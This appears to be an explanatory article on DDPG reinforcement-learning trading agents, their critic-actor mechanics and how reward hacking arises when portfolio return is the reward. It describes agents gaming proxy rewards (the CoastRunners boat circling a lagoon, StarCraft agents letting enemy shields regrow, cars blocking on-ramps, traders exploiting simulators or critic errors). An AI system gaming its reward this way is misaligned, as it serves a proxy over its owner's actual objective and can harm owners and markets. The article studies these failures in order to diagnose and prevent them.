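# Deterministic policy gradient trading agents and reward hacking when the reward is portfolio return

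## The trading agent, its reward and what reward hacking means

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for problems in which each decision is one or more numbers on a continuous scale. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) and tested it on more than 20 simulated physics tasks, such as balancing a pole or driving a car. Choosing portfolio weights is the same kind of problem, and finance researchers adopted DDPG within a few years, often with portfolio return as the reward. Return is easy to measure and close to what an investor wants, but it leaves some things out, so an algorithm that maximises it can score highly in ways the investor would have forbidden. This is usually called reward hacking.

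### An agent with one stock and some cash

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In a simple trading example, the agent manages a $10,000 account that can hold one stock and cash. At each day's close, it decides what fraction of the account to hold in the stock until the next close.

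The *state* is the information the agent has when it decides, such as the last 30 closing prices, its current holding and its cash. The *action* is the stock's new weight $w$ in the portfolio, between 0 and 1, with the remaining $1-w$ in cash. The *reward* is the number the agent receives a day later. If the reward is portfolio return, $w$ is 0.6 and the stock rises 2%, then the account grows by 1.2% and the reward is 0.012, less any trading costs. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training searches for a better one. Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, these form a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the state holds everything relevant to what happens next. In a real market, no list of past prices holds all of that information, so the framework only approximates trading.

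The agent maximises more than tomorrow's reward. Its target is the expected value of a discounted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 trading days away counts for about 37% of its face value. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next day matters. (Papers on reinforcement learning call the discounted sum the "return", an unlucky word in finance. "Total future reward" avoids the clash.)

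In *Practical Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Stock Trading*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a larger version with the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The state consists of prices, holdings and the cash balance, and the reward is the daily change in the portfolio's dollar value. Without discounting, these changes add up to final value minus starting value, so maximising their sum means maximising final wealth. On prices from January 2016 to September 2018, the agent turned $10,000 into $19,791, compared with $15,428 for the index. The paper also reports a better Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) than the index's. But the reward contains no term for risk, so the agent was not trained to balance risk against return.

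The one-stock agent hardly needs DDPG. A developer could divide the weight into 101 levels and use the older Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the value of every available action and chooses the one with the highest estimate. But the number of combined actions grows rapidly with more assets. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of a system with seven degrees of freedom, like the human arm, where three settings for each already make $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combined actions. Thirty stocks, each with a choice of buy, hold or sell, make $3^{30}$, about 206 trillion. Keeping the weights continuous does not help, because DQN would then have to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the best action. DDPG avoids this search by training two networks. The critic estimates the total future reward of an action, and the actor outputs the weights directly. Training pushes the actor towards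 actions the critic rates more highly.

### Two meanings of "realised return"

"Realised return" has two meanings, which lead to different rewards for the agent. One is the return that occurred, as opposed to the expected return. If the account went from $10,000 to $10,120, the realised return in this sense was 1.2%, whether or not the agent sold any shares. Computing it requires marking to market, which means valuing open positions at the latest price.

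The other sense comes from tax and brokerage. Fidelity describes realised capital gains as the profit an investor earns on selling, and calls any appreciation before the sale unrealised. Likewise, Interactive Brokers treats a loss on an open position as unrealised until the investor closes it.

Suppose the agent buys 60 shares at $100 and the price falls to $80. Its *portfolio return*, the change in account value, is a loss of $1,200, or 12%. Its *booked profit*, which counts gains and losses only when a position is closed, stays at zero for as long as the agent keeps the shares. An agent rewarded for booked profit could therefore postpone a penalty indefinitely by not selling. Xiong and colleagues reward the change in account value, but in dollars rather than as a proportion.

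### When is a reward hackable?

An owner's intended objective might be lawful long-run growth with tolerable losses. Nobody knows how to compute a daily number for that, so the developer trains the agent on a proxy reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the standard example of a proxy going wrong, which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The developers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant racing well. The trained boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without having to finish the race.

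Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take two reward functions, $\mathcal{R}_1$ for the proxy and $\mathcal{R}_2$ for the true objective, and write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the expected total reward of a policy under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

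$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. For the trading agent, let $\pi$ always hold 60% in the stock and $\pi'$ always hold 100%. If the stock beats cash on average, $\pi'$ has the higher expected portfolio return. But an owner who could not bear to lose half the account in a crash may still be better off with $\pi$, and one such pair is enough to make the rewards hackable.

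Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, but hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic for certain and the bedroom one time in ten then scores 1.1 under the proxy and is worth 1.1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores only 1 under the proxy but is worth 2, so the robot can increase its proxy reward by switching to a policy that is worse for the owner.

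Their main theorem generalises this. Over all stationary policies (fixed rules, which may involve chance), a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there times the discounted number of visits, so each reward function can be treated as a vector in the space of visit counts. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two reward vectors after removing the parts that no change of policy can affect and scaling both to length one. If they differ, a small change in the visit counts in the direction $u_1 - u_2$ changes the value under the first reward in proportion to $1 - u_1 \cdot u_2$, which is positive, and under the second in proportion to $u_1 \cdot u_2 - 1$, which is negative. When policies may randomise freely, some policy produces that change.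 The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets leave the same room for small changes. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, though it need not be the one the developer picked.

The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, so it applies to the 101-step version of the one-stock agent but not, as it stands, to DDPG with continuous weights. It also assumes that the true objective is a reward on states and actions, so a limit on drawdown (the fall in account value from its highest point so far) fits only if the state records that highest point. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee that hacking will happen. Their definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as when an excellent policy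 has a low proxy score but training would never find that policy. Still, the theorem does show that a proxy is not safe to maximise without limit merely because it resembles the objective.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too restrictive and instead compare against a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy: $J(\pi, \mathcal{R}) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \mathcal{R})$. In one of their simulations, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes under normal driving. Autonomous cars trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the main road sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. An investor's base policy could be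 a fixed mix of 60% stock and 40% cash. For an owner deciding whether to switch an agent on, "is it worse for me than the fixed mix?" is probably the more useful question, because they can try to estimate the answer.

### Four failures that look alike

A trading agent that performs badly looks much the same whatever the cause, and the literature does not always separate the causes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), for instance, classifies the exploitation of bugs in the environment as one of six categories of reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues separate bugs from bad rewards because fixing a bug means correcting the environment, while fixing a bad reward means writing a new one. A DDPG trader can also perform badly because of errors in the critic or ordinary bad forecasting.

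| Failure | Trading example | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking proper | The agent keeps the whole account in the stock, because portfolio return leaves out the owner's limit on losses. | The live account really earns the reward, while the owner's own measure gets worse. |
| Critic exploitation | After a price jump of a kind rare in the training data, the agent buys heavily because the critic overrates buying there. | The critic's estimate stays well above the reward the agent goes on to collect. |
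| Simulator exploitation | The agent moves huge sums in and out of a thinly traded stock at recorded prices that no real seller would have honoured. | The profit vanishes when the developer reruns the same dates with realistic trades. |
| Plain failure | The agent learned to buy every dip in a rising market, and then the market falls for a year. | Portfolio return and the owner's measure drop together on new dates, in a sound simulator too. |

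Poor live results after an excellent test fit both of the last two rows, so the choice of dates for a rerun matters. Rerunning the old dates with a corrected simulator exposes a bug, while running new dates through it exposes a strategy that had fitted noise or a market that has since changed. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) gives two cases from data-centre cooling. An agent trained on summer weather and used in winter is an ordinary failure. An agent that flips its settings back and forth, lowering energy use at each instant but breaking longer-term temperature limits, is hacking its reward. For suspected bugs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. If a ten-line trading rule earns the same absurd profit, the simulator is the likely cause. The same text describes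 the critic's problem as a policy choosing actions whose predicted value is high only because the critic extrapolates badly.

Dharna and colleagues concede that the border between a bad reward and a bad environment is fuzzy. They describe a StarCraft II benchmark in which agents rewarded for damaging enemy shields let the shields grow back so that they could damage them again. After the developers patched that, the agents broke the simulator. For trading, a workable way to decide unclear cases is to ask whether the agent would also earn the reward in a live account. If a simulator omits commissions and the agent trades very frequently as a result, it would not earn that reward in a live account, so the fault lies in the simulator.

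An agent can also behave badly because it has learned too little. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows this on a grid of 25 squares with two pits and a goal worth 10 points. When falling into a pit earned 5 points, the agent went for the pits in all ten training runs, even though the best policy under that reward was to walk to the goal, for a value of 6.38 against roughly 4 for the pit. The agent had found the nearer pit first and never explored enough to learn the better policy. Jueng admits to having first misread this case as reward hacking. When a pit earned 20 points, going for it was optimal, so the same behaviour was a correct response to a bad reward.

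A trading agent that holds only cash for a whole year poses the same puzzle, and nobody can settle it by computing the optimal policy for a real market. A partial substitute is to run the fixed 60% mix through the same simulator under the same reward. If the mix collects more reward than the agent did, the agent has not learned to maximize its reward, and redesigning that reward may not help. This result would not rule out reward hacking, however. Skalse and colleagues point out that not all known cases of hacking are optimal under the proxy, so an agent can hack its reward even if it has not learned to maximize it.

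### What "safe" means for a trading agent

Such an agent is safe only if it meets four separate conditions. First, its losses are bounded. The owner sets a limit in advance, such as a 15% drawdown, and the agent and the controls around it keep to that limit as far as markets allow. Losses can still exceed the limit if a price jumps past the level at which a sell order should have triggered. Second, the agent trades lawfully, so it does not place fake orders or push a closing price, even when doing so would be profitable. Third, its behaviour matches the intended objective and not only the proxy. Fourth, it does not harm the market it trades in.

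All four appear in Hall (2024), *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall wants trading algorithms to have internal stop limits and a human with a kill switch. He also wants firms to train the algorithms on the regulatory rule book, then test whether they comply with the rules as such or merely avoid getting caught. He worries that an agent trained to profit from other traders' flows might learn that turmoil is most profitable, and so amplify a shock. Hall presented these as risks of future systems, not as anything visible in markets at the time.

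The last claim does not follow from the other three. Hall treats each trader's return as itself a proxy for what society wants, which is a stable and efficient market. So an agent can do what its owner wants and still harm the market. If a thousand small accounts run similar agents with similar loss limits, a sharp fall in price makes them all sell at once. Each agent is limiting its losses legally and as its owner intended, but together their sales drive the price down further.

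## How DDPG turns returns into a trading policy

In DDPG, a day's return affects the actor only through the critic. The return changes the critic's estimates, and the actor then shifts its portfolio weights in the direction that increases those estimates. A theorem from 2014 shows that these shifts raise the expected reward, provided the critic is accurate.

### The deterministic policy gradient theorem

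Write the actor as a function $\mu_\theta(s)$ that takes a state $s$ and returns portfolio weights, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the network. Training has to find the small change in $\theta$ that raises $J$, the expected total future reward. This is hard because a change in $\theta$ alters both today's weights and the states the agent meets afterwards. Many researchers had believed that a deterministic policy had no such gradient, or that computing it required a model of the environment. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved otherwise:

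$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^\mu}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right].$$

Here $Q^\mu(s,a)$, which the critic estimates, is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the actor's policy. The average is over $\rho^\mu$, the distribution of states visited under that policy, with later states given less weight.

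The factor $\nabla_a Q^\mu$ is the critic's slope with respect to the action. If it is positive for a stock, holding slightly more of that stock would raise the expected total reward. The factor $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta$ is the actor's slope with respect to its parameters, which measures how far each portfolio weight moves when a parameter changes slightly. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) points out that multiplying the two factors applies the chain rule. The product gives the effect of each parameter on the expected total reward through the portfolio weights, and the expectation averages this effect over states.

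The formula has no separate term for the changed mix of future states. To see why, write $V(s) = Q^\mu(s, \mu_\theta(s))$ for the value of a state under the current actor. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta V(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The first term covers today's action and everything that follows from it. The second is the same expression one day later. Substituting it into itself again and again leaves one product of slopes for every future state, weighted by the discount, and that sum is the theorem.

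A random policy draws its action from a probability distribution, so estimating its gradient means averaging over actions as well as states. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ as the policy becomes less random. Silver and colleagues showed that the deterministic gradient is the limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero, and it needs no sampling over actions. They compared the two approaches on a task with a single decision made up of 10, 25 or 50 numbers, and with 50 the deterministic version did better by several orders of magnitude. The rewards in this task contained no noise, while daily stock returns are mostly noise, so the advantage may not carry over to a portfolio of 50 assets.

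### The algorithm, step by step

Lillicrap and colleagues used neural networks for both actor and critic, and borrowed two devices from DQN to keep training stable. One is the replay buffer, a store of past experience. The other is the target network, a slow-moving copy of a network that is still learning. DDPG therefore keeps four networks: the actor $\mu_\theta$, the critic $Q_\phi$, and their copies $\mu_{\theta'}$ and $Q_{\phi'}$. At every step the algorithm does the following:

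1. **Act.** The agent takes the actor's output plus random noise, $a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \mathcal{N}_t$.
2. **Store.** It saves the transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in the replay buffer and discards the oldest one if the buffer is full.
3. **Sample.** It draws a batch of $N$ past transitions at random.
4. **Form the target.** For each of them it computes $y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{\phi'}\big(s_{i+1}, \mu_{\theta'}(s_{i+1})\big)$, the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
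5. **Fit the critic.** It changes $\phi$ to reduce the squared error $L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(y_i - Q_\phi(s_i, a_i)\big)^2$.
6. **Move the actor.** It changes $\theta$ in the direction $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_a Q_\phi(s_i,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s_i)}\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s_i)$.
7. **Update the target networks.** It sets $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$ and $\phi' \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\phi'$, with $\tau$ close to zero.

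The stored action includes the noise, while the target assumes that the actor will choose without noise from the next day on. This makes the algorithm off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the current actor from actions that the actor would not have chosen. Neighbouring days resemble each other, and training on them in order would make the networks' updates swing back and forth, so random sampling also helps by breaking up the sequence. But the average in step 6 is over the states in the buffer rather than those the current actor would visit, so it only approximates the gradient in the theorem. Lillicrap and colleagues note that nothing guarantees convergence when the critic is a neural network.

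Without target networks, every change to $\phi$ would also change the target that the critic is trained to match. Lillicrap and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001, so each target network needs about 700 updates to close half the gap to the network it copies. When they removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their environments.

Their other settings suit simulators that produce unlimited data. The buffer held a million transitions, each batch had 64, and most tasks took up to 2.5 million steps. Xiong and colleagues trained their stock trader on prices from 2009 to 2014, roughly 1,500 trading days. At 2.5 million steps, an agent would pass through those days more than 1,600 times. The noise would vary its actions between passes, but the prices would not change.

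### One update by hand

Suppose the one-stock agent holds a weight of 0.6, the stock rises 1% and cash earns nothing. The account grows by a factor of 1.006. Many developers use the logarithm of this factor as the reward, because daily logarithms add up to the logarithm of total growth. The reward is then $\ln 1.006 = 0.00598$. If the target networks value the next state at 0.050 and the discount is 0.99, the target is

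$$y = 0.00598 + 0.99 \times 0.050 = 0.0555.$$

If the critic estimates 0.045 for this state and action, the error is about 0.0105. A critic update that reduced the error by a tenth would raise the estimate to about 0.046.

Of the critic's 0.0555 target, 0.006 came from the market and the rest came from the target networks, so nearly 90% of the target is an earlier estimate. The error was positive because the target networks gave the next state a high value, which does not show that 0.6 was a good weight. A single transition gives the critic information about only one weight. To learn how value changes with the weight, it has to compare the results of different weights in similar states.

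The actor's step uses the critic's slope and does not use the day's 1% gain. Suppose the slope at a weight of 0.6 is 0.02, so that adding 0.01 to the weight would add 0.0002 to the estimated total. The actor produces a score $z$ and converts it into a weight with the S-shaped function $w = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At a weight of 0.6, $z = 0.405$ and the weight changes by $w(1-w) = 0.24$ per unit of score. The product of the two slopes is $0.02 \times 0.24 = 0.0048$. With a deliberately large step size of 10, the score rises by 0.048 to 0.453 and the new weight is 0.611. If the critic's slope were −0.02, the weight would fall to 0.588.

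In practice each step is far smaller. Lillicrap and colleagues trained the actor with a learning rate of 0.0001 using Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps for each parameter. A small slope that keeps the same sign can then move the actor about as far as a large one, so a slight but persistent error in the critic can change the portfolio substantially.

### From network outputs to portfolio weights

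The actor's raw outputs can be any numbers, so the developer must choose how to convert them into positions. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) gives each asset a score $z_i$ and applies the *softmax* function, $w_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The weights are positive and add up to one, which rules out borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall). With one stock and cash, softmax reduces to the S-shaped function above. It never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the agent cannot sell out of a stock completely. It also flattens at the ends. At a weight of 0.99 the actor's slope is 0.0099, so the same critic slope gives a gradient 24 times smaller than at 0.6. An agent that has put almost everything into one stock may therefore be slow to learn to reduce that position.

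Clipping, which cuts any output beyond a limit back to the limit, has a worse version of this problem. Once the limit binds, a larger order changes nothing, so the critic's slope doesn't push the actor's output back within the limit. Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020), at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, had this problem in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*. They clipped positions at a maximum size and subtracted a smooth penalty from the reward when an agent tried to exceed it. Without the penalty, half of their 16 agents diverged.

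Developers who want short positions often use the tanh function, which gives values between −1 and 1. *DeePM* (2026), a trading system without a critic, divides the network's tanh output by each asset's recent volatility, so the same output gives a position twice as large in an asset half as volatile. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the range from −1 to 1 for the number of shares to buy or sell, and forbids a negative cash balance. Because its agent chooses trades instead of portfolio weights, the same output can mean a small part of a large account or most of a small one.

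Lu's (2023) *Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Portfolio Optimisation* allows negative weights for both stocks and cash. The best portfolio in Lu's simulated market, ignoring market impact, borrows 172% of the account's value to hold 273% of it in two stock funds and a gold fund. If all three fell by 37% before the agent could trade, the account would be wiped out and the log reward would be undefined. A long-only agent without borrowing cannot lose everything unless all its holdings become worthless, so the choice of encoding limits how much a bad policy can lose.

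### Why costs link one day to the next

Weights drift even when the agent does nothing. After the 1% rise, the stock's share of the account is $0.606/1.006 = 0.6024$, and getting back to 0.6 means selling a little. Jiang and colleagues include the fees for such trades in the reward,

$$r_t = \ln\left(k_t\; \mathbf{w}_{t-1} \cdot \mathbf{y}_t\right),$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists each asset's new price divided by its old one and $k_t$ is the fraction of the account left after fees. *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses the same reward.

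*Cryptocurrency Portfolio Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains DDPG on four coins, computes the reward as the weighted average of the coins' log returns instead of the logarithm of the weighted average of their gross returns. This reward understates the benefit of spreading money across assets. For example, if half the account is in a coin that doubles and half is in one that halves, the average log return is zero, but the account grows by 25%.

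Costs also make today's best action depend on yesterday's. Suppose the agent has 0.6 of its account in a stock and considers moving to 0.9, at the 0.25% commission that Jiang and colleagues assumed. The trade costs 0.075% of the account. If the stock is expected to beat cash by 0.04% a day, the extra 0.3 earns 0.012% a day and recovers the commission on the seventh day, ignoring the cost of selling later. An agent that considers only the next day's return would not make this trade. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should make it if the advantage is likely to last, and once it holds 0.9, it does not have to pay the commission again the next day. Because the cost of an action depends on the current weights, they belong in the state. Jiang and colleagues keep a record of past weights for this purpose, and the policy in *Cost-Sensitive Portfolio Selection via Deep Reinforcement Learning*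 (2020) takes its own previous action as an input.

The critic is meant to enable this kind of planning, and Chaouki and colleagues tested whether DDPG learns it. They simulated trading an asset with a partly predictable return in three settings where they knew the best strategy or a close approximation, which served as the reference. When costs grow with the square of the trade size, the agent should move only part of the way to its ideal position each day. When costs are proportional to trade size, it should do nothing while its position is within a band around the ideal, and otherwise trade only to the edge of the band. With proportional costs and a cap on positions, it should jump to the cap whenever the signal passes a threshold. When the rewards contained no noise, the agents earned on average about 98%, 95% and 95% of the reference strategies' rewards, though the last figure counts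 only agents that converged. The agents also learned the no-trade band without any hint that one existed. So DDPG can learn to trade off costs against later gains, at least with unlimited simulated data and a signal it can observe.

### When each day is a separate choice

Most backtests assume that the agent's trades do not move prices. *Plan Before You Trade* (2026) calls this the standard price-taker assumption, and it is reasonable for small orders in heavily traded assets. If trades are also free, the problem that DDPG was built to solve disappears. Let $x$ be the market information the agent sees today and $x'$ what it will see tomorrow. With log return as the reward,

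$$Q^\mu(x, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{y}) \mid x\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\mu(x') \mid x\right].$$

The agent's weights affect only the first term, because tomorrow's prices don't depend on what it holds today and it can move to any portfolio tomorrow for free. The second term therefore doesn't affect the slope, and the best weights are those that maximise tomorrow's expected log return, whatever the discount factor. Lu describes the result as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees some information before each choice but the choice has no effect on later ones.

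The reduction also works for proportional return, but not in general for the dollar gains that Xiong and colleagues use, because an account that doubles today can earn twice as many dollars tomorrow. A reward that depends on past results, such as a drawdown penalty, would also make one day's trades affect later rewards.

*Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) keeps trading costs in the reward and the previous position in the state, but fits its critic to the immediate reward alone. An agent trained this way would turn down the seven-day trade above. In *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) bounds the loss from always making the choice with the highest one-day reward. If departing from that choice once could never add more than $\varepsilon$ to total future reward, the loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$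 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Without costs, then, the critic seems to add very little. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) notes that the reward function is known, so once the day's prices are in, the developer can compute what every other portfolio would have earned. For the stock that rose 1%, the slope of the reward at a weight of 0.6 is $0.01/1.006 = 0.00994$. DDPG does not use this formula. It estimates the slope by comparing noisy results at different weights, and it also estimates a future value that is irrelevant to the choice.

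Jiang and colleagues knew of DDPG but skipped the critic because they thought training two networks was difficult and sometimes unstable. Instead, they trained one network directly on the gradient of average log return. *DeePM* also optimises net return directly. This approach can account for trading costs because the fee is a known function of the old and new portfolio weights, so the developer can differentiate through a whole sequence of days. Chaouki and colleagues acknowledged that they could have used the known structure of their rewards in the same way.

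The critic still has some advantages. It summarizes a long future in one number, so training does not have to work through hundreds of days at a time. It can also handle rules that have no useful derivative, such as whole-share orders or the rule Yang and colleagues use to sell everything when markets become turbulent. It is most useful when nobody can calculate an action's effects in advance, such as when a large order moves the price for days. But researchers usually train the critic in backtests that assume no market impact, where it is least necessary and cannot learn how large orders move prices.

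### What a deterministic actor changes

After training, the developer switches off the exploration noise, so the same state always produces the same portfolio. This makes the agent easy to audit, because anyone with the network and the day's inputs can reproduce a trade. With a random policy, they would also need a record of its random draws.

A deterministic actor would try only one action in each state, so it needs an external source of exploration during training. Lillicrap and colleagues added noise from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each value resembles the one before, because it suits physical objects with momentum, which portfolio weights lack. With their settings and a time step of one, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.38, enough to push a weight of 0.6 below 0 or above 1 on roughly one day in five. A trading developer has to shrink the noise or add it to the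 scores before softmax turns them into weights. Each random trade costs money in a live account, though not in training on recorded prices.

DDPG also updates the actor using only the slope of the critic's estimates at the current portfolio weight, whereas DQN, with 101 possible weights, would compare all 101 estimates. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the outcome as a local maximum. If the critic's estimates had a low peak at 0.3 and a higher one at 0.9, an actor starting at a weight of 0.2 could settle at 0.3.

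The actor also cannot distinguish a real opportunity from an error in the critic. The deterministic policy gradient theorem assumes the true action-value function, $Q^\mu$. Silver and colleagues warn that with an approximate critic, the update may not increase expected return. They give conditions under which an approximate critic preserves the true gradient, but a neural network critic does not generally satisfy them. Where the critic overestimates an action's value, its gradient points towards that action, and the update moves the actor's output the same way.

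A live agent needs only the actor, and developers normally discard the critic after training, so live trading doesn't show whether the actor is exploiting the critic's errors. To look for this, the developer has to keep the critic and record its estimate with every trade.

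## What the critic learns from noisy returns, and how the actor exploits its errors

The critic has to learn the value of each portfolio from daily returns, but one day's return provides very little information about an asset, so the critic's estimates contain errors. Because the actor follows the slope of those estimates, it tends to move toward portfolios that the critic overvalues.

### How little a day's return reveals

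Suppose a stock's expected return exceeds that of cash by 0.03% a day, or about 7.5% a year, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. After $n$ days, the standard error of its average excess return is $1\%/\sqrt{n}$. The average stands two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1\%}{0.03\%}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}400.$$

That is 17 to 18 years of trading, and the calculation assumes that the expected return stays the same throughout.

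The critic's task is harder because it has to determine whether a weight of 0.7 beats a weight of 0.6 from data that include only one weight per day. If exploration scatters the weights around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the critic fits a straight line to the resulting rewards, the standard error of the slope is about $0.6/0.1 = 6$ times larger than before. The critic therefore needs 36 times as many days, which is about 160,000 trading days, or more than 600 years.

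Replaying old prices with fresh exploration noise removes most of this handicap, since the critic eventually trains on many weights for every date, but it adds no new dates. With the roughly 1,500 days on which Xiong and colleagues trained their agent, the standard error of this stock's average return would be 0.026%, nearly as large as the 0.03% average.

### Why the critic overrates what the actor chooses

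Picking the highest of several noisy estimates leads to overestimation even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose five actions are equally good, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the five errors averages 1.16, so the action that looks best will look 1.16 units better than it is, on average.

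The same thing happens with stocks. If 30 stocks with independent returns all have a true average return of 0.03% a day, the one with the highest measured average after 1,500 days will show about 0.083%. An agent that buys it on that evidence expects nearly three times the return it will get on average. Real stocks tend to move together, which makes the gap smaller.

DQN puts the highest estimate into its training target, so the excess enters the next round of estimates. If every state had five such actions and the errors never averaged out, the bias $b$ would satisfy $b = \gamma(b + 1.16)$, which gives about 115 units at a discount factor of 0.99. Double DQN reduces the bias by using one network to choose the action and another to value it. Brini and Tantari (2021) simulated traders that chose among five trade sizes, and double DQN got better results than plain DQN in every test.

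DDPG never compares a list of actions, so it was less obvious that it had the same problem. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it does, under one main assumption. Imagine updating the same actor in two ways: along the critic's slope, which gives $\mu_{\text{critic}}$, and along the true slope, which gives $\mu_{\text{true}}$. For small enough steps of equal size, and averaging over states,

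$$Q_\phi(\mu_{\text{critic}}) \;\ge\; Q_\phi(\mu_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\mu(\mu_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\mu(\mu_{\text{critic}}).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because following the critic's slope raises the critic's estimate fastest, and the right-hand one holds because following the true slope raises the true value fastest. The middle one is the assumption that, on average, the critic does not underrate the actor that the true slope would have produced. Together they imply that the critic overrates the actor it has trained. Fujimoto and colleagues also compared DDPG's estimates with the rewards its policy went on to collect in two simulated walking tasks, and found a clear overestimate in both.

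Suppose the stock in the one-stock account is no better than cash, so every weight has the same true value, say 0.050. After a few lucky days at high weights, the critic might value a weight of 0.9 at 0.060. Its estimate now rises with the weight, so over many updates the actor moves from 0.6 to 0.9. The critic's target for the previous day includes its estimate at whatever weight the actor now chooses, so that target rises by $0.99 \times 0.010 = 0.0099$. Once the critic has fitted that target, it also values the previous day's state more highly, which raises the target for the day before that.

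Small errors can cause trouble because they accumulate. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the critic learns the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of its future fitting errors. An overestimate of 0.01% a day, a third of the stock's expected excess return in the first example, therefore adds 1% to the estimated total at a discount factor of 0.99.

In a physics simulator, the actor would soon try the overrated action and receive a lower reward than the critic predicted, which would let the critic correct its estimate. A trading agent's reward also falls short, but the shortfall is tiny compared with the daily noise. If the agent trains on recorded prices, it also sees the same lucky days on every pass. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) warns that building targets on overrated actions speeds up the overestimation, and that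 an agent may suddenly lose a policy it had already learned. Chaouki and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their trading simulations. Early in training, their agents often came very close to the best strategy, then became unstable and settled on a slightly worse one.

The critic can be wrong about what a portfolio would have earned on the recorded days, and better training methods can reduce that error. The recorded days can also be unrepresentative of the market, and reducing the resulting error requires more data or outside knowledge about returns.

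### What TD3 repairs

Fujimoto and colleagues built their remedies into an algorithm called Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3). It trains two critics and gives both the same target,

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} Q_{\phi'_j}\big(s',\, \mu_{\theta'}(s') + \epsilon\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small random number. It also updates the actor less often than the critics.

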